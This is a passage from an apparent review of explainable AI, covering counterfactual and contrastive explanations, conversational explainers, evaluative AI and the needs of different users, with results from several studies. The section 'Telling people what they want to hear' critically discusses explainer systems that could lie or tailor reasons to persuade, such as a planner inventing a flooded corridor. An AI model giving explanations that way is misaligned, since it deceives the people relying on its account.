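Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation: find the median value of the feature, work out how far each person is from it, and take the median of those differences. A few extremely rich applicants hardly affect this number. If the spreads are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job, the three single changes compare as follows:

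| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 48 | 20 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |
| Debt from 10 to 5 | 20 | 5 / 4 = 1.25 |
| Years in the job from 2 to 4 | 20 | 2 / 2 = 1.0 |

The applicant is therefore told about income. Without the scaling, the distances would be 8 for income, 5 for debt and 2 for years in the job, so the explanation would be about years in the job. If the bank recorded that time in months, the last distance would be 24 and the explanation would be about debt. Comparing the applicant with the neighbour gives years in the job whatever the units, because the two differ in nothing else. All these explanations are true of the formula, but the applicant will probably see only one.

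Adding up the absolute differences instead of squaring them also keeps the explanation short. Getting half of the missing 4 points from income and half from years in the job gives a total of 0.9, which is more than changing income alone, so the search changes only income. With squared differences, the smallest total would come from an income of about 43.9, a debt of 9.0 and 2.6 years in the job, which is hard to remember and even harder to act on.

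### Many answers, some of them useless

Wachter and colleagues accept that the closest counterfactual may not be the most helpful and recommend giving people several. For a complicated model, the search can get stuck on different counterfactuals depending on where it starts, so they already run it from several random starting points. The different counterfactuals it finds can serve as alternatives. The lender still has to decide how many to show and in what order.

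Distance also seems to be a poor guide to which counterfactual people would choose. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot study that common measures such as proximity did not match users' preferences. Its proposed measure, AWP, predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84.37% accuracy and improved on the existing measures by 34%. A further study used interviews with 43 participants to examine how people choose, including whether they prefer round numbers even when those require a larger change. The pilot result is useful for giving people advice they like, but a counterfactual they prefer may still leave them with a wrong idea of how the model works.

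Some computed changes are impossible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then searched for the changes that would bring each prediction to the average. When they measured distance by squared differences without scaling, the search gave race fractional and negative values, although the data had only 0 for "white" and 1 for "black". When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. They fixed this by adding up absolute differences, each divided by the variable's spread. The student's counterfactual then had an LSAT score of 32.4 instead of 48, with the grades unchanged. In a second example, on diabetes risk, they also kept every variable within its range in the training data.

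A counterfactual can use possible values that the person can't attain. One black student's counterfactual combined an LSAT score of 33.5 with being white. The student can't act on this, but it reveals that the prediction depended on race. A lender that prevented its search from changing race would give more practical advice but remove this evidence. Even when the search can change race, a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged doesn't prove that the decision didn't depend on race, because, as Wachter and colleagues warn, each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

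Features can also be causally linked. The refused applicant may be able to earn 48 only by changing employers, which would reset the years in the job to zero. The new score would be 24 − 8 + 0 = 16, the same as before, and the applicant would need an income of 56 to get the loan. Wachter and colleagues admit that their method treats features as independent. They argue that people can still use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, since correcting a wrongly recorded income wouldn't change the recorded years in the job. They also think that an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and to explain to the public. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as a way to check a decision, but a weak one when the lender offers them as advice. Wachter and colleagues do suggest computing linked changes together, such as income and career. A structural model would do this with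 an equation for the link, because changing one variable also changes those that depend on it.

Finally, the explainer often has to guess the foil. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the explainer needs to know which one the person had in mind. With only two, there is little to guess, and contrastive and counterfactual explanations become hard to tell apart.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studies agents, which are programs that choose actions based on their goals, beliefs and preferences. In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of that action lists six reasons, including that a colleague named Ann was not in her office, which ruled out getting coffee there. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow someone else's card, two reasons are enough: its own card was available,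 and it preferred to use that. If the user doesn't name an alternative action (a foil), Winikoff's program considers every action the agent could have taken instead and includes any reason relevant to at least one of them. This cautious approach makes the explanation longer. When a foil was named, contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, their median length stayed roughly constant once the full explanations had more than ten reasons.

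### Contrasts with a likely mistake

Another solution is to predict the foil. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) collected answers from people working without help and trained a model to predict what an average person would choose. They then tested explanations that compared the system's recommendation with that choice.

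Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, fairly inactive, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates for her, while many people would choose resistance training. The conventional explanation covered the intensity, benefits and social setting of pilates. The contrastive one described resistance training as possibly better for building muscle, but focused on flexibility. GPT-4, a language model, wrote both kinds of explanation. It based the contrastive ones on a list of differences derived from the researchers' own scoring formula.

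The analysis covered 628 participants in five groups. Each participant did 5 tasks without help, then 14 under their group's conditions, and then 5 more without help. The last 5 tasks measured how much participants had learned, adjusted for their results on the first 5.

| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the system when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 32% | – |
| Conventional explanation | 39% | 58% |
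| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw conventional explanations, and were about as accurate while using the system (56% against 58%). The evidence that the foil has to be good is weaker, because the predicted choice's advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a fairly sensible choice for the character.

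Participants whose own choice was used as the foil didn't learn significantly more than those given conventional explanations, although their own choice ought to be the perfect foil. They also felt less competent and less free than those who saw the predicted choice, perhaps because they kept seeing their answers described as inferior. How competent participants felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned, so a survey of their feelings would not have shown which explanation taught them most.

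None of the explanations eliminated over-reliance. When the system was wrong, participants who used it chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. In those tasks the foil was wrong too, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants simply chose the better of two bad options, for which the contrastive explanation gave a decent argument.

The experiment also doesn't test whether contrast helps people understand how a model works, because the researchers simulated the system. They set it to be right 71.4% of the time and took its wrong answers from the model of the average person. The contrastive explanations, however, always drew their reasons from a scoring formula fitted to an expert's judgements. So when the system was wrong, the contrastive explanation justified the recommendation without describing where it came from. The experiment is still good evidence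 that contrast can teach people about exercise, at least within a single session.

### Trust without preference

Winikoff's experiment on software agents compared contrastive explanations with full ones and with none. He analysed answers from 104 people after excluding others who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent ratings. Each read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

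Participants preferred the contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. They also rated the two kinds about equally for quality and level of detail. Yet people who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more, a difference that asking for their preferences alone would have missed. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17.

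It is unclear whether the higher trust is a benefit. The group with no explanations had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either other group's. In two scenarios, people who got the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. The contrastive explanations may therefore have done well mainly because the full ones did harm. Winikoff suspects that the full ones were too long or too complex. He describes the systems as trustworthy, which makes more trust in them a good thing. But the experiment included no untrustworthy system, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in such a system too.

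The choice of foil may account for some of the mixed preferences. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that was true of both methods. Someone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at that moment would not have learned the reason. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

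He also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why" questions, but they made people significantly better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

### Trials of counterfactual explanations

Trials of counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 48", have been less encouraging. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a study of loan decisions in which participants who saw counterfactuals understood the information about the AI less well than those who saw the AI's output without an explanation (p = 0.039). They also understood their explanations less well than participants who saw feature-based ones (p = 0.015). These participants were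 making the loan decisions themselves, whereas Wachter and colleagues had proposed counterfactuals for the person affected by a decision, who knows their own circumstances and has a reason to change them.

How people want to use an explanation matters in other settings too. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual with causal explanations of events in a smart home, and found that counterfactuals were sometimes short and practical because they proposed a specific change that would resolve the situation. The study had only 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts. The researchers also reminded them before each scene that every explanation was correct, so their choices can't show whether they would have noticed a false one.

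*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested whether counterfactuals fall short because they name a single value. Participants saw no explanation, an importance score for each feature, a counterfactual with a single value (a point), or a counterfactual with a range of values (an interval). Earlier work had supported point counterfactuals, but this study did not confirm their benefits. Compared with no explanation, only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they demonstrated.

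For the refused loan, the point counterfactual would be an income of 48, and the interval would be any income of 48 or more. Deriving the interval from the point requires the formula, so an applicant who hasn't seen it can't tell from "48" alone whether 50 would also be enough.

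## Does an explanation have to be a conversation?

Miller's review makes two separate claims in calling explanation social. An explanation must fit what the explainee already believes and wants to know, and the explainee must be able to ask further questions, object and continue the exchange. A designer can meet either requirement without the other. A bank could send each refused applicant a letter that leaves out what they already know and addresses the comparison they have in mind, but gives them no way to reply. Or it could publish a calculator that turns any income, debt and years in the job into a score. People could use it to answer as many questions as they liked, but it would take no account of what they believed.

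### Rules of conversation

Hilton's conversational model, which Miller's review adopts, is mainly about fitting an explanation to the listener. Hilton treats explaining as something one person does for another. The explainer first works out what caused the event, then picks the causes that fill a gap in the listener's knowledge.

Hilton takes the rules for the second step from Grice. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests that Grice's four maxims may also hold for explanations of AI. The maxim of quality requires the speaker to be truthful and have evidence, so the bank can't cite the employer's prospects, which its formula leaves out. Quantity requires as much information as the listener needs and no more. Relation requires relevance, so an applicant who asks why the neighbour got the loan should hear about years in the job. Manner requires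 clarity, so the bank can't give "+4 for debt" without explaining it.

How to satisfy Grice's maxims of quantity, relation and manner depends on the listener, but whether an answer is true does not. A system that followed those three maxims but neglected quality, the maxim of truthfulness, could give short, relevant and clear answers that are false. Grice was also describing speakers who cooperate, whereas a lender and a refused applicant may want different things.

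The work of the philosopher Douglas Walton also supports the claim about asking back. He models explanation as a dialogue and adds an examination stage to establish whether the person receiving the explanation has understood it. With Floris Bex, he later combined explanation with argument, so that this person can also challenge an answer. The refused applicant might dispute an input by replying that she has been in her job for four years, not two. A system that could only explain would repeat the wrong figure.

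### A protocol drawn from transcripts

Walton's models were largely theoretical. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from 398 actual explanation dialogues. They took these from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question sessions on the website Reddit and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each fragment by hand, for instance as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument, then grouped the labels and studied the order in which they occurred. The resulting protocol works roughly as follows:

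1. Someone opens a topic with a question, an explanation or an argument.
2. If it was a question, the explainer either answers it or asks for clarification.
3. The explainee acknowledges the explanation, asks a follow-up question or disputes it.
4. A follow-up question leads to further explanation of the same topic, as often as necessary.
5. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, in which the other party can accept the point, counter it or explain further.
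6. The dialogue ends when someone acknowledges an explanation or argument, or when nobody takes it further. A new topic starts a new dialogue.

Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 people playing *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. A program predicted the opponent's plans from their moves and eye movements, and a hidden researcher turned the predictions into chat messages. In one dialogue, the agent said the opponent was looking at the line from Duluth to Omaha and would extend it to Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh and got a further explanation. When the player then objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, the agent agreed and added that the opponent was now looking there.

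Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, people combined moves that the protocol allows only in sequence. The 96 matches are weaker support for the protocol than they seem, because the hidden researcher followed it too and ended any dialogue in which the player broke it. The test also didn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone understand the predictions or play better.

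In the transcripts, nearly all types of dialogue most often ended with an explanation, so there was usually no final check that the explainee had understood it. The protocol has no examination stage like Walton's, only an acknowledgement, and people can say "okay" to something they haven't understood. Arguments occurred in every type of conversation between humans except the question sessions, but hardly ever in conversations with chatbots, perhaps because the chatbots of the time were too limited to argue with.

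### Correcting the user's picture of the system

Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) expressed the claim about fit mathematically in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They studied planners, programs that search for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner has a model of which actions are possible, what each requires and how much each counts against a plan. The user also has some idea of that model, and where the two differ, the planner's best plan can look foolish to the user.

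An explanation, in this approach, is a set of corrections E to the user's model. Let π be the plan, M the planner's model and H the user's idea of it. The explanation succeeds if:

- π has the lowest possible cost in M, and
- π also has the lowest possible cost in H + E, the user's model after the corrections.

Suppose a hospital robot takes a 90-metre corridor when there is a 40-metre one. The user doesn't know that the door to the short corridor is locked at night, that a lift is out of order or that the robot's battery is half empty. The planner could list all three facts, but it can find a shorter explanation by trying one correction to the user's model at a time and working out the best plan in the corrected model. Once it adds the locked door, the long corridor is the best route and the search can stop.

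The shortest explanation can fail when the user learns more. If the user later finds out that a porter can unlock the door, but not how long the porter takes to arrive, the detour looks foolish again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a stricter kind of explanation that further corrections can't overturn, which in this example would have to mention the wait.

This makes the idea of leaving out what the listener knows precise enough to compute. But the planner needs H, which is in the user's head. If the planner wrongly assumes that the user knows about the lock, it will explain the wrong thing.

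### Systems that take follow-up questions

Interaction can replace some of the guesswork about what users believe. Sokol and Flach (2020) argue in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that if people can adjust an explanation themselves, the designer doesn't need to model their beliefs in advance. Their system gives counterfactual explanations in a natural-language dialogue. The user can restrict which features the counterfactual may change and ask "What if?" about other values.

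At the invented bank, the applicant would first hear that an income of 48 would have been enough. If she said that her income couldn't change, the system would offer the next-nearest change, four years in the job. If she ruled that out too, it would offer a debt of 5. Sokol and Flach contrast this with dashboards that let people switch between charts but not change what the explanations contain. They built their system on a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of simple tests, so they could guarantee that the explanations were correct.

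They also suggest using such questions to look for unfair treatment. A lender might sensibly stop its search from suggesting a change of race, but an applicant could still ask what would have happened if her race alone had been different. However, enough answers could reveal the model, allowing people to copy or game it. Someone who could see the bank's scores could recover its whole formula with only four well-chosen queries.

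TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, takes typed questions about models that predict diabetes, rearrest or loan default. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) criticises it for relying on templates and a limited set of predefined queries. *SimXAI* (2026) replaces TalkToModel's conversational part and reports that participants then gave 227 correct answers to questions about explanations, against 138 with the original. It also reports that 80% preferred the new version, 16.7% preferred TalkToModel and 3.3% had no preference. These percentages would fit a sample as small as 30. The results are good evidence that the new chat interface is better than the original, but they don't show that people need a chat interface.

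Newer assistants use a language model to run the explanation methods. The user types a question, and the language model selects a method such as SHAP and puts the result into words. Users can ask questions much more freely this way, but the model's wording can make a correct attribution misleading.

### What the trials found

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several of these designs. Its 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got the advice without explanations. A second also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals. The other three groups could get the same five kinds of explanation through a chat: one with buttons, one that also steered people towards the features they had said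 mattered to them, and one in which GPT-4 answered typed questions.

| Group | Kept a correct judgement when the advice was wrong | Switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Chat about the user's own criteria | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
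| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than someone who had accepted all the advice. All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice. The GPT-4 chat did this significantly more than the dashboard, although its users spent nearly twice as long on the study. GPT-4 users also scored lowest on a test of understanding, which compared the features they said they had used with SHAP's ranking. The other chats did not significantly improve understanding over the dashboard. The test is rough, because someone can know what a model relies on and disagree with it.

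The GPT-4 group was added after He and colleagues had preregistered the rest of the study, so its result needs repeating. GPT-4 is also old by now, and a newer model would probably write better answers, but nothing in this trial suggests that better writing would make people more careful.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked people to catch a model's mistakes. They trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so it made errors such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All 42 participants saw plots of how each feature affected the predictions. Half could also question an assistant built on a language model, while the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers then took the help away and tested what people had learned.

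Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, with an average error of 99 against its 121. But the assistant made no significant difference:

| Measure | Assistant | Fixed page |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Regions of large error identified | 34% | 31% |

An estimate from 42 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, so Kruschel and colleagues are too confident when they expect, because the differences were so small, that a much larger sample wouldn't change this. They also report that participants made only modest use of the help, and the readable plots may have left little for an assistant to add.

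So the evidence that an explanation should fit its recipient is much stronger than the evidence that it should be a conversation. But these trials did not test the best reason for letting people reply, which is that they can correct mistakes about their own case. The participants judged other people's loans or predicted bicycle rentals, and had no private knowledge of the case. A loan applicant knows how long she has been in her job, but a fixed explanation gives her no way to correct the record.

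### Evidence instead of recommendations

In the loan trial, people always saw the AI's recommendation before making their final decision. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this is a large part of the problem. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision they think is right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

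Miller thinks most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, including systems that give the contrastive explanations he did so much to promote. When a system explains why it recommends A rather than B, it gives the reasons for A and against B. Miller now calls this persuasion, since someone who suspects that B is right learns little about what supports it.

His alternative, evaluative AI, supports the user's own reasoning. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. The doctor picks a diagnosis to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma. The tool lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

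Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who did best formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a feature supports a hypothesis:

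weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose 60% of borrowers who repay have been in their job for five years or more, but only 20% of those who default. Being in a job that long then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of repayment. If the percentages were the other way round, the weight would be −1.1. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

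The 302 participants judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices but no prediction.

| Group | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the model's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
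| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw the evidence for every price took no longer than the others. They also did slightly better on a score that rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones (0.27, against 0.29 for those who saw the prediction; lower is better).

However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence for all three prices reduced wrong acceptances by about 21 percentage points and increased wrong rejections by about 7. If those rates held for other models, and both mistakes were equally serious, the benefit would disappear once a model was right about three quarters of the time. The method also depends on good evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and in a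 follow-up experiment everyone who saw it chose medium, but the price was high.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, with or without help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The study found no significant difference in accuracy, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those who had no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

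Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias, and in a criminal investigation it could well lead to more false accusations. In this task, though, people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so a lower standard was not necessarily worse. The finding that expertise gave no protection is also limited, because the "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this sort of puzzle.

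*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a hospital. It reports on 18 months spent with a team in Norway whose system estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Standard explanation methods didn't satisfy the clinicians. They came to trust the system when a simple graph let them check its predictions against their own assessments. But the system still gave a prediction, and the team could show it only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the study doesn't show whether it would have improved their decisions.

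Miller expects evaluative AI to take more effort, and he recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. It suits a loan officer better than a refused applicant, who has no decision left to make and needs to know what the bank did.

### Telling people what they want to hear

The main objection to fitting explanations to the listener is that a system that models people's beliefs can use those beliefs to please or persuade them. In the robot example, falsely telling the user that the short corridor was flooded would make the detour look best, just as the truth about the lock did. Chakraborti and colleagues keep their corrections honest by taking them only from the planner's own model. Without that restriction, the lie about the flood would pass their test of success, which requires only that the plan now make sense to the user.

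Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation system should exploit human limitations or protect people from them. They cite Derek Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely. They hope interaction will help, because users can keep asking for detail until they are satisfied with their understanding. But people can be satisfied too soon. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) describes a user named David who asks an AI travel planner why it recommended a destination. He is happy with the answer and has no reason to ask anything else, even though the answer may not have been the most accurate one.

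He and colleagues similarly found in their loan trial that participants who thought they understood the system well, and who trusted it more, also tended to over-rely on it. A designer who compared chat interfaces by users' ratings of their own understanding and trust could easily choose the most persuasive one.

The danger depends largely on which information from the listener shapes the system's answers. In Sokol and Flach's design, the applicant chooses which features may change and the decision tree determines the answer, so two people with the same figures who ask the same question should get the same reply. A system that adjusted its answers to how convinced people seemed would lack that safeguard. If a bank had refused two applicants on identical figures, the system could give one reason to the applicant who was about to complain and another to the one who was ready to give up.

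## What do developers, users and auditors need from an explanation?

A bank may have good reason to explain the same refusal differently to the programmer who maintains the formula, the loan officer who can overrule it, the applicant and the regulator, because each has something different to do next. But it is wrong to give different reasons to two applicants with identical figures. In some cases nobody needs an explanation.

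### When no explanation is needed

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two cases in which a system can do without explanations. In the first, a bad output has no serious consequences. In the second, people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it isn't perfect. The paper's examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A missorted letter only arrives late, but a faulty collision-avoidance system can kill people, so only the second case can apply to it.

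Elsewhere, they argue, people need explanations because nobody could fully specify what the system should do. This incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers who are unsure where a missile is can quantify their doubt and reason with it, but they can't do that with a requirement they never wrote down. A medical system might aim to control cholesterol but ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every kind of unfairness in advance. Explanations give people a chance to notice such gaps.

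Credit scoring meets neither condition. A refusal matters to the applicant, and testing how well a formula predicts repayment will not show that the formula is fair or that the bank recorded this applicant's years in the job correctly. The argument is slightly incomplete here, since it concerns whether people in general can trust a system, and someone may have good reason to doubt one output of a system that is usually right. Ad servers are also a doubtful example, because a server that showed well-paid jobs mainly to men would do harm, even though a badly chosen shoe advert does not.

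Needless explanations cost money. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that tells customers why it did *not* flag each of their transactions as fraud. At one cent per explanation and 100 million transactions a day, the company would spend a million dollars a day on explanations customers don't want. They also doubt that people who got credit want an explanation, but an auditor might, because favouritism would show up in the approvals.

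### Four groups and one refused loan

Even for the invented bank's one-line formula, the four groups need quite different things:

| Group | Question | Useful answer | Test | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Where does the formula go wrong, and why? | Errors grouped by type of applicant, with the features involved | Plant a fault and see whether they find it | Attributions for one applicant at a time |
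| Loan officer | Should I overrule this refusal? | The score of 16, the threshold of 20, what the formula ignores and how often it errs on similar cases | Count wrong refusals accepted and right ones overruled | A long list of attributions |
| Applicant | Is my record right, and what could I change? | The recorded 40, 10 and 2, the threshold, and several changes that would be enough | See whether people spot a wrong entry, and whether the suggested change secures the loan | "+4 for debt" |
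| Auditor | Does the bank treat applicants acceptably overall? | The formula, the business rules, a log of all decisions and the means to run new cases | See whether a second auditor can reproduce the findings | A few convincing explanations chosen by the bank |

### Developers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. The organisations that used explanations of individual outputs mostly gave them to their own machine-learning engineers. Of the eight uses listed in the paper's summary, five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people affected. The interviews are old, and most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the same non-profit, the Partnership on AI, so the findings can't show how common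 each use is today.

Data scientists told the interviewers that they wanted to find the kinds of input on which a model did worse than average, and to drop features it didn't need. They also wanted a warning when incoming data began to differ from the training data. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to know which drifting features strongly influenced the model.

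These questions are about many cases, while the popular methods explain one case at a time. One company interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues detected drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output, and found them helpful for examining false alarms in a single video. But the company had 100 million frames, and averaging the heatmaps was useless, presumably because a pixel that shows a mouth in one frame may show a window in the next. The engineers considered clustering the heatmaps, but people would still have had to label each cluster. Attributions for a loan model are easier to combine, since "income" means the same thing for every applicant.

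Developers also need explanations that look wrong when the model relies on the wrong evidence. The video company found that its detector for raised cheeks was looking at the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) cites a breast-cancer classifier that made accurate predictions by detecting the resolution of the scanner's camera. A radiologist would find a faithful explanation of that classifier absurd, which would alert its developer to the problem.

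Yet the organisations interviewed generally relied on experts to judge whether an explanation was good. One complained that LIME's explanations didn't fit human intuition. LIME does have a weakness, since its results can vary with the random sample of altered inputs. But a team that rejects explanations because they surprise its experts will also reject some that reveal faults. Planting a fault, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow behind the wolves, is a better test because the right answer is known. For developers, the test should hide the fault among thousands of cases.

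### People who act on the output

A doctor or loan officer has to decide in each case whether to follow the system's recommendation. That depends partly on information the system could not have had. Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan, and the loan officer learns that the applicant has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. She can judge how much this matters only if she knows that the system uses current income. If she thinks the new salary has already been counted, she will let the refusal stand.

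Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, doubt that a list of symptoms contributing to a flu prediction, like the one LIME gives, would meet a doctor's needs. (This is Sarah Miller, not Tim.) They collected questions that users might ask and sorted them into nine categories:

- how the model works overall
- why it gave this output
- why it didn't give another
- what would happen if the input changed
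- what would have to change to get a different output
- what could change without affecting the output
- what data the model learned from
- what kind of output it gives
- how well it performs

They then matched the first six questions to the available methods. An attribution for a single case answers only the second question, "why this output?" The last question is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to disagree with the model. For example, a doctor who knows that a model often misses flu in elderly patients can watch for that.

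Liao and colleagues used the question bank in interviews with 20 designers and similar practitioners at IBM. They had built it around what existing methods could answer, so it could easily miss needs that no method met. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a process that starts with users instead. The researchers interviewed nine doctors and research nurses about a system for predicting adverse health events. They asked what questions the AI would have to answer to be useful, then why the person wanted to know and what sort of answer they expected. These follow-up questions matter because a doctor who asks "why?" may be looking for a mistake or for something to tell the patient.

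Time and skill also limit what such users can take in. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone deciding at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 features, doesn't understand them and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. An explanation is also dangerous if it can make the reader lose sight of the prediction. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a judge reads that a defendant's unstable employment and criminal record were the most important features in a prediction of reoffending, and throws out a plea agreement even though the model predicted a low risk.

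A study of fake product reviews shows that technical explanations can be hard to use. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people six reviews, each with two explanations of why a system had judged it real or fake. One highlighted the words that had most influenced a classifier. The other was a short text in which ChatGPT gave reasons, for instance that the reviewer had called the same product a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). On average, they preferred the text for understandability (1.31), trust (1.22) and help with the decision (1.20). They often called the highlighting confusing or arbitrary. Real and fake reviews use much the same words, so a highlighted word on its own means little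 to a shopper.

These numbers are weaker evidence for the written texts than they appear. The highlighting explained a classifier trained for the task, while ChatGPT explained its own classifications, so participants were comparing explanations of two different systems. Naveed and colleagues had instructed ChatGPT to be "convincing" and to reason from cues that ten university-educated people had mentioned in interviews. They say that they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's logic and did not test faithfulness. Yet one of the three questions used to calculate the understandability score asked participants which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent.

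ChatGPT had also classified every review correctly, so participants never needed to disagree with it, and the study measured their opinions instead of their decisions. A proper test would include wrong outputs and count both kinds of mistake, as the trials with loans and house prices did. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using as a baseline how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. The study does show that highlighted words are a poor aid for shoppers. The contradiction about the two gifts is a better aid because anyone can check it against the review, whether or not it influenced the classification.

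### People affected by the decision

Gilpin and colleagues argue that most methods produce "inside" explanations, suited to developers, and that the public needs "outside" ones. Someone refused a loan wants to know why, and what would have changed the result. If they would have got the loan by earning $1,000 more a month, they have something to aim for, but if the result depended on a factor they can't change, like race in the law-school example, they may have grounds for a complaint.

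Attributions serve neither purpose well. One company in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues hoped to eventually give customers explanations such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", along with the direction of the effect. For the invented applicant, whose attributions were −5, +4 and −6, this format would give 33% for income, 27% for debt and 40% for years in the job. She would not learn the threshold or what would get her over it. She might also conclude that she had to wait years, although an income of 48 would have been enough.

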